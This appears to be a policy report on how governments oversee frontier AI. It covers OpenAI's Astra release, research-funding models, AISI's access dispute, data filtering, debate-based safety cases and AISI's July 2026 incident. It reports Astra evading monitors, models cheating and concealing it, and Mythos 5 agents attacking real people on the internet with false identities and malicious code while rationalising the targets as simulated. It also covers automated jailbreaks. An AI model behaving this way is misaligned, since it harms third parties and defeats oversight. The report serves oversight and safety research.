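The system card contains no figure for Sol on the supply-chain test. On 28 September, AISI announced that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. These rates probably come from a different version of the test, since they don't match the card.

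So on release day a reader learned that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and 25 days later learned that it was worse on one government test. Both findings may be accurate, because each test covers a narrow range of behaviour. But an official who had finished the third step in early September would have had to revisit it.

#### Alternatives and a finding that would reverse the decision

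OpenAI did not publish a list of the options it rejected, but a reader can find some in the card because OpenAI uses them elsewhere. For instance, it trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy, which it applies to accounts that look risky. OpenAI could have applied that policy to everybody, or kept the whole model within Daybreak for longer.

The stricter options would largely burden legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that even the chosen safeguards might stop work unrelated to cybersecurity. In biology, SecureBio, a nonprofit, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These rates come from test prompts, so nobody can multiply them by OpenAI's traffic to count real refusals, but they show that the extra protection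 came with more refusals of harmless requests.

Researchers who had built monitors might think of other options. OpenAI could hold each risky action until the monitor had cleared it, which would slow down every task that involved one. It could also require Astra to reason at greater length on cyber tasks, because longer reasoning was mostly easier to monitor. That would use more computing power and might not work, since some of the attacks Astra made when it had information about the monitor involved no written reasoning, even at the highest effort setting. An agency could test both ideas on an open-weight model and bring its measurements to the meeting.

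OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It did not give the limit, so an official could start by asking for it. AISI's follow-up work suggests a second condition for reversing the decision. OpenAI's main reason for accepting weaker monitoring would be much less convincing if Astra attacked outside targets just as often when it showed no suspicion that it was in a simulation.

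### What outsiders could not learn

OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the system card as a "public summary" of an internal report that informed its leaders' decision. OpenAI left out some details because they would help attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the full report compared alternatives, or whether anyone at the company argued for waiting. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI knew before the release how Astra compared with Sol on AISI's test.

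Another uncertainty concerns Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on how easy reasoning must be to monitor.

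OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. To check this, someone would have to train models that differ only in whether they have loops, then compare how much control they have over their reasoning. A government team could do this with small models, but the results might well differ at Astra's size, and only OpenAI can run the experiment at that size.

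Even with access before the release, AISI could not answer some of these questions. It did not have time to complete tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. Up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from the long cyber tests. The card reports AISI's work on alignment and monitoring, but it does not report that AISI tested the filters meant to block criminal use. AISI had tested such safeguards on an earlier model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

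### How agencies get information from developers

AISI tested Astra under a voluntary arrangement. Voluntary testing can produce findings that a company would not have sought, as the supply-chain test did. But the developer controls how long the testers have and what they see, and in 2026 AISI learned that it can lose access altogether.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

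The code of practice that accompanies the Act is particularly useful for the procedure above. Companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, must give the EU AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. These explanations cover much of the first and fifth steps. An agency outside the EU could ask a developer for a copy, since the company has already written the report.

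OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how it complies with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Much of what happens before a release may therefore be outside it. Astra was among the first frontier models to appear after the Commission's powers took effect. The public may not find out whether the Commission has asked about it, because the Act requires officials to protect confidential information that companies give them.

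#### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could see the options it rejects and the arguments about them. Outside testers currently get much less access. Apollo Research, one of Astra's outside testers, had three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

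The value of the pledges will depend on their terms. If the company chooses and pays an evaluator, and the evaluator needs its permission to publish, the evaluator may learn a great deal and be unable to tell anyone. An agency should ask whether embedded evaluators can read internal safety reports, attend the meetings where staff decide on a release, and talk to governments without the company's approval. The two companies' pledges had evidently not settled the matter, since in late November the British prime minister was still seeking international agreement that independent experts could check how developers manage risks.

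#### Safety cases for training runs

In September OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. Safety cases usually concern finished products, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about deployment. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

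Starting earlier matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, that staff would notice if it tried, and that they could stop it in time. The company could test the second claim by planting a fake violation and measuring how long staff take to respond.

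A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a product, because the model changes during the run. For example, Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during training, so a safety case that relied on reading that reasoning would have weakened week by week, even if it had been sound at the start. The developer would need to repeat the key tests during the run and decide beforehand which results would lead it to stop the run.

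OpenAI had already faced this kind of decision. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It described those requirements publicly only in general terms, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were enough. Work on the Astra line has continued since, and by November AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. An agency that wants to know what a safety case for training would look like could ask OpenAI to write one for the August restart, since the company already has the evidence and knows how the run turned out.

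## Choosing between in-house work, grants and contracts

Some of the questions about Astra that outsiders could not answer need research, such as whether a monitor still catches an AI agent's sabotage when the agent knows about the monitor. An agency can have its own staff study this, give a grant to researchers elsewhere, sign a contract with a laboratory or firm, or run a joint project with a developer. These options differ in speed, price and who gains the experience.

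### The four arrangements

In-house researchers could run the experiment on an open-weight model. They would ask the model to hide flaws in code and have a second model look for them. In half of the runs, they would tell the first model that the second would check its code. If the early results looked strange, they could change the experiment the same afternoon. They would also remember the versions that failed, and could use classified information about real attacks. But a team takes a long time to build, and the agency has to pay for it every year, even in years when its speciality matters less.

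With a grant, the agency pays for a project that outside researchers largely design. A university group might propose something nobody at the agency had considered, such as looking for a mathematical limit on how much an AI agent can hide. The group gains most of the practical experience, and the agency may learn little more than any other reader of the paper unless its staff follow the project closely. Grants are also a poor fit for secret work, because academics need to publish.

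Grants are often slow to start, but they don't have to be. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends small, fast grants for early ideas. It cites a finding that more than 10% of projects in an earlier American scheme of this kind led to "transformative" results. Without a similar figure for ordinary grants, this does not show that speed helped.

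With a contract, the agency specifies a task and pays for the result. It might hire a security firm to spend six weeks trying to get sabotage past a monitor. Contracts suit clear tasks with deadlines, but the agency has to know what to ask for, and a firm that finds something more interesting halfway through has little reason to pursue it. The agency should also check how much of the firm's income comes from developers. Kraprayoon suggested that American agencies use prizes, which cost little unless somebody succeeds, and flexible agreements that avoid some of the paperwork of ordinary procurement.

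An agency can also contract with developers themselves. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggested that the US testing centre subsidise computing for companies' alignment teams or help companies build stronger teams to monitor models. The research would then happen where the most capable models are, but the agency would be paying companies whose decisions it has to judge.

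In a joint project, the agency's staff and the developer's staff work together on the developer's systems. Only this arrangement could show whether a monitor catches misconduct by the AI agents a company uses internally. Kraprayoon proposed a consortium in which companies would supply model access and computing credits. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face, and the companies would keep full commercial rights to the results. The main weakness of joint projects is that a developer can refuse to take part, limit what the agency's staff see, or insist on approving what they publish.

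The table compares the four for a typical project. The entries are judgements, and a well-written agreement could change some of them.

| Arrangement | What the agency learns | Speed | Independence from developers | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Results and practical experience | Fast once the team exists | High | Strong | Salaries, computing and premises every year |
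| Grant | Mostly what the researchers publish | Often months before work starts | High, unless developers help pay | Weak | Easy to share with other funders |
| Contract | The answer to the question it asked | Weeks to months | Depends on the firm's other customers | Strong if the contract requires it | Usually agreed in advance |
| Joint project | How a developer's own systems behave | Depends on the developer | Low | Strong, sometimes too strong to publish | Little money but much staff time |

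### How AISI combines them

AISI has in-house teams, gives grants, and works with developers on their models. For example, its red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express. The team shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the flaw and reports back. This is less than a full joint project, because developers do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their top models.

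#### The Challenge Fund

In March 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project to academics and non-profit organisations in any country. DSIT (2025), AISI's parent department, said that priority would go to work that would not happen without the grant. This condition is sensible for a public funder but hard to check, because applicants have an incentive to say they need the money.

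Under its first terms, AISI could take up to 12 weeks to shortlist an application and up to 12 more to decide on the full version, with time in between for the applicant to improve it. A researcher could therefore wait about six months for an answer, and a new generation of models might appear in that time. AISI would normally pay only at the end of the project, after approving a final report. A university can usually wait that long, but a small charity may be unable to pay its staff in the meantime.

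The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund received more than a hundred applications in its first three months, and potential applicants asked for a clearer and faster process, according to the Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. In what appear to be later terms, the Institute promises a decision within four weeks of a full application and monthly payments for work already done. The fund closed soon after that, on 1 August 2025, according to an official notice from the AI Security Institute (2025).

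#### The Alignment Project

A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, began two days before that date. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced more than £15 million for it, and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that the total had grown to £27 million for about 60 projects by February 2026. That averages about £450,000 a project, although grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

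AISI shares the cost with many other funders, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, several charities and two British research agencies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the funders choose projects. Applicants first describe the problem and their proposed solution in no more than 500 words, with a timetable and a rough budget. AISI assesses whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, new and useful in practice, and whether the team is likely to deliver it. Each shortlisted applicant then spends four weeks improving the proposal with an expert "research sponsor" whom AISI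 assigns. A panel independent of the sponsors makes the final assessment. This is wise, because a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal will probably want it to succeed.

Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. This gives companies some influence over which research on their own products goes ahead and could bias the selection. An agency that copies the scheme should at least publish which funder scored which application.

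The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and AISI shortlisted 101. About one in 13 applicants and about six in ten of those shortlisted received money. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. Reading 800 applications at half an hour each would take ten people the whole week.

Research sponsors can stay involved after the award, and grant-holders report on their progress before each payment. AISI can therefore learn about failed attempts and changes of plan that a final paper would omit. It will learn more if its staff have time to talk to the researchers, but a sponsor with six projects may do little more than read the reports.

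Funding can also be unpredictable. When the first awards came out, a second round was due to open in summer 2026, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely", though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A university group that hired people in the hope of a second award would have to find money elsewhere.

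### Budgets, staff and equipment

The British government has backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), according to the New York Times report. This is probably a total for several years. The US centre receives about $10 million this year. Another press report put that at roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which would make AISI's budget about $80 million a year. In its July 2026 annual report, DSIT (2026) said that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

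Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the US centre at least $84 million a year, which would bring it level with AISI. The Institute for Progress had earlier proposed that sum for a staff of 184, or about $457,000 per person including computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 22 people. The same $10 million could instead fund about 16 grants of the Alignment Project's average size, but that would leave no money for staff to select the projects.

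AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up far larger pay packages at AI companies. That salary is high for a government but may not keep people who have standing offers from developers. An average Alignment Project grant would cover a £145,000 salary for about three years, excluding pension, office and computing costs. Grants are not much cheaper per researcher, but the agency can stop making grants more easily than it can dismiss staff.

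Computing costs are easy to underestimate because researchers have to repeat the same test many times. Suppose a test of an AI agent costs $20 per run, and a team needs 500 runs for each of five versions of the instructions on three models. That comes to $150,000, about as much as a researcher costs. If all 60 Alignment Project projects shared Amazon's credits equally, each would get at most about £83,000, so a project that trains large models would need more.

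The agency also needs somewhere secure to do the work. AISI's red team has extracted a recipe for making anthrax from a chatbot, and such output is too dangerous to keep on an ordinary office computer. Agents being tested need to be isolated too, because several developers' agents have escaped their test environments. Fist and colleagues list AISI among the organisations that have reported cybersecurity incidents in which models were hard to monitor or control.

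An agency that holds a developer's unreleased weights also becomes a target for thieves. Fist and colleagues recommend that the US agree on security guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. An agency can avoid much of this expense by testing the model on the developer's computers, but the developer may then be able to watch the tests.

None of this gives the agency access to a model before release. In September 2026, AISI found that its access depended on the American government, even though it has more staff and money than most such bodies.

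### The access dispute of September and October 2026

AISI had unusually good access earlier in the year. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive it, and published its findings six days later.

Anthropic did not share a later version, Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express later reported that AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to other leading models.

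On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make American systems secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the administration's policy for every new frontier model, although Astra had evidently reached AISI before release.

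A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the British government said in public only that AISI was still working closely with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

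The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He announced on 12 October that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

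The dispute lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report to The Telegraph's. AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since before Politico's report, and Narayan did not say whether it had since received that model. Even a 17-day delay could matter, because if a developer had released a model during that time, AISI would have had to start its tests after the public could use it.

Grants and contracts might not have solved the problem. An American laboratory under contract to AISI might have kept its access, but AISI would have depended on the laboratory's account of its findings. A British university with a grant would have been in a weaker position than AISI. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

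### What an agency can study on open-weight models

An agency that loses early access to hosted models can still do much mitigation research on open-weight models it has already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw them. How much it can do depends largely on whether it wants to study a method in general or one company's version of it.

| Research topic | What the agency can do with open weights | What still requires a developer |
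|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Train a model to refuse, then try to undo the training | Checking how a new hosted model responds before release |
| Filters on requests | Build filters, attack them and count mistaken refusals on test prompts | Measuring errors on the developer's real traffic |
| Monitoring and control | Have one model supervise another that is trying to cheat | Finding out whether the newest model can evade the company's monitor |
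| Detecting sandbagging | Examine the model's internal activity while it underperforms | Confirming that the method works on the largest models |
| Vetting and account bans | Very little | Nearly everything, including how often impostors get through |

For some of these topics, open weights are better than early access to a hosted model. A developer may let outside testers only send prompts and read replies, which isn't enough for researchers who study a model's internal activity. Researchers can also retrain an open-weight model in several ways and compare the results, which a developer is unlikely to let them do with its main product.

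A result on a smaller or older model may not hold for a new one, as AISI found with its tools for detecting sandbagging. A team that had studied only Astra's predecessors would also have been overconfident in monitors that read a model's reasoning. An agency can partly guard against this by testing a mitigation on open-weight models of several sizes. If the mitigation gets worse as the models get larger, the agency should expect it to be even weaker on frontier models, although the trend may not continue smoothly.

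Agencies can also buy access to hosted models after release, like any other customer. The White House request did not affect this, because it concerned early access to new models. But a company may close the account of a customer who keeps asking about anthrax, and British customers could not buy access to Mythos 5.1.

### Whether AISI should fund other people's research

The dispute led some observers to ask what AISI should focus on if it can no longer count on early access. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wanted it to support British firms that evaluate AI and to deepen its research on neglected problems, such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. They warned against "becoming a research funder", arguing that AISI should not overstretch its technical staff, who are its most important asset.

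They made the point in a single sentence, and AISI was already funding research by then. But a rough estimate shows why they might worry. Suppose that AISI's staff spend half an hour on each of 800 applications, and that research sponsors give each of 101 shortlisted applicants one day a week for four weeks. Suppose also that each of the 60 funded projects then takes half a day a month. The first year would require about 800 working days, or nearly four full-time people. That is a small share of AISI's more than 100 technical staff, but most of the work requires alignment specialists. If there were 15 of them, the fund would take up a quarter of their time.

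The main argument for grants is that they reach people who will never work for the government. A professor of mathematics in Toronto is unlikely to give up her post and move to London for a civil service job, but she might spend two years on an alignment problem if a grant paid for her students. Kraprayoon observed that much of the critical expertise is now in universities, start-ups and AI companies rather than traditional government laboratories. The Alignment Project's first grants went to projects in eight countries. It also invites applications from researchers in fields such as cognitive science who may never have thought about alignment, and whom an agency would probably never reach by hiring alone.

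This is a good argument for public grants, but it leaves open who should run them. Another agency could handle the applications, contracts and payments while AISI chose the research questions and helped judge the proposals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly recommend that AISI set research priorities with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funder of ambitious research. Kraprayoon instead proposed recruiting researchers for fixed terms to run small, fast grants, which would free permanent technical staff for other work.

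The 800 proposals are a good guide to what researchers think is possible and which problems they avoid, so AISI would lose useful information by handing over the whole process. It should probably keep the scientific decisions and give the administration to somebody else. If AISI's records showed that sponsors spend only a few hours on each project, there would be less reason to change anything.

### Matching the arrangement to the purpose

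An agency can choose by asking what it needs to have when the project ends:

- If it needs staff who can question a developer's choices, it should do the work in-house.
- If it needs the answer to a precise question by a certain date, it should sign a contract.
- If it needs new ideas, or more people working on a neglected problem, it should give grants and assign someone to follow each project.
- If it needs facts about a developer's own systems, it should propose a joint project and settle the right to publish before work begins.

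Two conditions override these choices. Ordinary grants are unsuitable for work that must stay secret. If the agency intends to use a result as independent evidence about a developer, that developer should not pay for the research or control what the researchers publish. A new agency should also hire two or three researchers before it funds anyone else, so that it has staff who can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

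For the question about monitors and sabotage, the agency could begin in-house with open-weight models, since its staff will later have to judge developers' monitors. Once it had a monitor that seemed to work, it could pay a security firm to attack it for six weeks. If the attacks failed, the agency could ask a developer to run the monitor on a sample of the company's own agents and share the results. If every monitor failed for the same reason, a grant would make sense because the agency would need ideas that its staff did not have.

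## What government teams have worked on and found

Most published examples of government research on mitigations come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its research agenda, AISI chooses topics by considering how much harm a risk could do, how far the most advanced models make it worse, and whether a government-backed organisation is the best place to develop the solution. The third criterion distinguishes a public agenda from those of universities and companies, which also look for serious risks that AI makes worse.

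### What a government is well placed to study

An agency can apply this test by asking what it has that a university or a company lacks, such as classified knowledge of real criminals and hostile states. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Home Office, among others.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and other parts of government wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without being caught. The police know which crimes are common and which steps criminals find difficult, while a company mostly has to guess. The government teams expanded the set by rewording the requests, sent them to a range of models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI tells developers where it finds gaps so that they can train their models to refuse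 more consistently. It acknowledges that the tests used only single text requests and measured only whether a model complied.

The test also favours safeguards for open-weight models. A company that sells access to a hosted model can protect it with filters and account bans, so it has little commercial reason to develop protections for copies that other people run. One aim of AISI's research on these safeguards is to find out "whether feasible solutions exist".

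Only the state can carry out some measures. In early 2026, AISI advertised for a new team to study how AI agents could escape human control and what the British government could do about it. The advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, gives monitoring infrastructure, containment protocols and "compute governance" (controlling who can use large amounts of computing power) as examples of mitigations to analyse. A developer has little reason to work out how a government should respond if an AI agent spreads across other people's computers, and lacks the national security contacts to do it well.

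This test is easy to pass, however, because an agency can usually find some reason why a topic suits it. In April 2026, for instance, AISI published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The paper found that the phrasing of a question affects how sycophantic the answer is. A university could have done that study. To make the test stricter, an agency could require each proposal to name the information, access or power it needs that only a government has.

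### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so users of open-weight models can easily undo the training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI tried instead to stop the model from learning the dangerous material.

The researchers trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), which is small by frontier standards. They trained some models on the full collection of text and others on the same collection after removing text on "dual-use" biology, which could help with either medicine or weapons. They then compared the two groups on general abilities and on questions that stand in for the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

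The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tasks but badly on the questions about dangerous biology. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the work, reports that the filters also removed a significant amount of harmless text, though the models kept most of their performance. The researchers expected that better filters could remove much less.

The more important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, so the researchers retrained the filtered models on biology papers that experts had labelled as risky. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). This was a large improvement, because users could typically undo earlier protections for open-weight models within a few hundred steps.

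Tampering may still be cheap. By a standard rule of thumb, retraining a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes less than a day on one high-end AI chip. Collecting and labelling the papers is probably harder. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur who lacks that expertise, but a well-staffed group could assemble more material than the researchers used and train for longer. The study does not show whether filtering would still work in that case.

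Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models had not memorised the material, but they could still use it when it appeared in a prompt, for example from a connected search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find, and an agency would still need other measures.

The questions measured knowledge, and someone who can answer questions about a pathogen may still be unable to grow it. Filtering has to happen before training, so adding it to a finished model means training a new one. A rule requiring filtering would have to reach developers months before there was a model to test.

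In October 2026, AISI tested filtering again, this time on models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. It found that filtering was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training). This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the models are of different kinds. But an official who had read only *Deep Ignorance* might have recommended filtering for every open-weight model in biology. On a maturity scale, filtering has worked on small language models, but that doesn't mean it will hold up elsewhere.

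On the same day, AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to a dangerous tool will achieve less than it seems to, because people could have an agent rebuild it.

### A safety case based on debate

AISI has also studied problems that have no working solution to test. In 2025 its researchers sketched an alignment safety case based on debate between two AI systems.

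Suppose an AI agent at a company builds a new monitor and reports that the monitor catches 99% of rule violations. The agent wrote thousands of lines of code, more than any employee has time to check. A second AI system, rewarded for finding mistakes, objects that the agent left the hardest cases out of its test. An employee now has to check only that objection. If it is correct, the agent loses the round. Over many rounds, the agent should learn that false reports lose because an equally capable opponent exposes them.

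The sketch is about an agent of this kind, which does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by producing false results. The sketch divides the argument that the agent is safe into four claims.

| Claim | Why it remains unproved |
|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate | The agent may never have tried the best arguments, or may be holding back |
| An agent that debates well is mostly honest | A dishonest agent might win with an argument too tangled for its opponent to refute |
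| It stays honest after the company starts using it | Further training would have to correct any change before it did damage |
| The company can tolerate the mistakes that remain | The mistakes might be concentrated where they do most harm |

The harm an agent's errors cause depends on which tasks they affect as well as how many there are. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 10,000 small tasks wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, colleagues will probably catch the important ones. But if they all fall on the tasks that test safety measures, the company could end up relying on a monitor that doesn't work.

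In March 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had described much the same difficulties as problems that alignment methods must together solve. People must be able to reward good work that they cannot efficiently judge. The AI system must do its best when it helps them supervise, and its random errors must not form a pattern that defeats what people intended. AISI pays outside researchers to work on problems like these through the Alignment Project.

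The sketch contains no measurements, so it is not evidence that debate works. It is mainly useful to a government because it shows what a developer would have to prove. If a company said that its models keep each other honest, an official could ask how the company knows that its critic model performs as well as it can, and whether it has checked where the remaining errors occur. Companies also have strong reasons to study alignment, but less reason to publish the weakest points in their own arguments.

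### Attacks and cheating

Much of the research at the AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for failures in safeguards that developers already use. AISI tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter requests and replies. It also built AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, and found leading models "surprisingly compliant" with these tasks even without a jailbreak. Simple jailbreaks that had worked on chatbots also worked on agents, and the jailbroken agents could still carry out harmful multi-step tasks. AISI now uses AgentHarm, including some tasks it keeps secret, to test models before release.

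In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes the 40-fold rise in the time its experts needed to find one less encouraging, because expert hours are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes once a program can find jailbreaks.

AISI also studies how to supervise AI systems that may be working against their operators.

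AISI has also tested models for cheating, which means completing a task by a route they were not supposed to use. On 21 July 2026, it reported that every model it had tested had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI concluded that catching them would probably require robust monitoring. A week later, it discovered that models in one of its own tests had misbehaved much more seriously.

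### The July 2026 incident

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks. In July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new network with an existing one. The agents had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the simulation and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

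| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The agents never broke out of AISI's isolated machines. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to test the models at their most capable.

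These figures are not a good guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The five other models took no such actions in their 44 runs, but even if those runs had been independent, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about 6.6%.

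#### Consequences

AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, although some had limited effects. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a purpose-built secure environment. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code, and anyone who used the project could then have installed it.

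The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of the 28th. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI then told GitHub, which hosted the project. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted.

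AISI published its account on 4 August. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that another tester, Irregular, had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access, and that the models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

#### Causes and changes

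AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had no system designed to monitor evaluations as they ran. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought it necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable without going out of scope. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed.

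AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It said it would limit how far a misbehaving agent can reach, check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and build monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also planned a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for cases it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

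AISI stressed that customers cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested. This is more reassuring for the public than for the organisations that Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work. iTnews pointed out that these organisations receive the model without the safety filters that Anthropic builds into Fable 5, the generally available counterpart to Mythos 5.

### Two investigations of the same behaviour

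The August report left open whether the agents had believed their targets were real. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour. They had worked independently of each other (AISI, 2026).

#### AISI's experiments

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original test as a simulation, so that the model could misbehave without reaching real people. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, the kind that lets an agent continue a task too long for its memory. They then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would do harm. Because both versions began at the same point, the researchers could compare the model's answers with its actions.

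Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

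In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It never gave invalid reasons for thinking that a target was real. AISI called this "motivated reasoning" because the errors all favoured continuing with the task.

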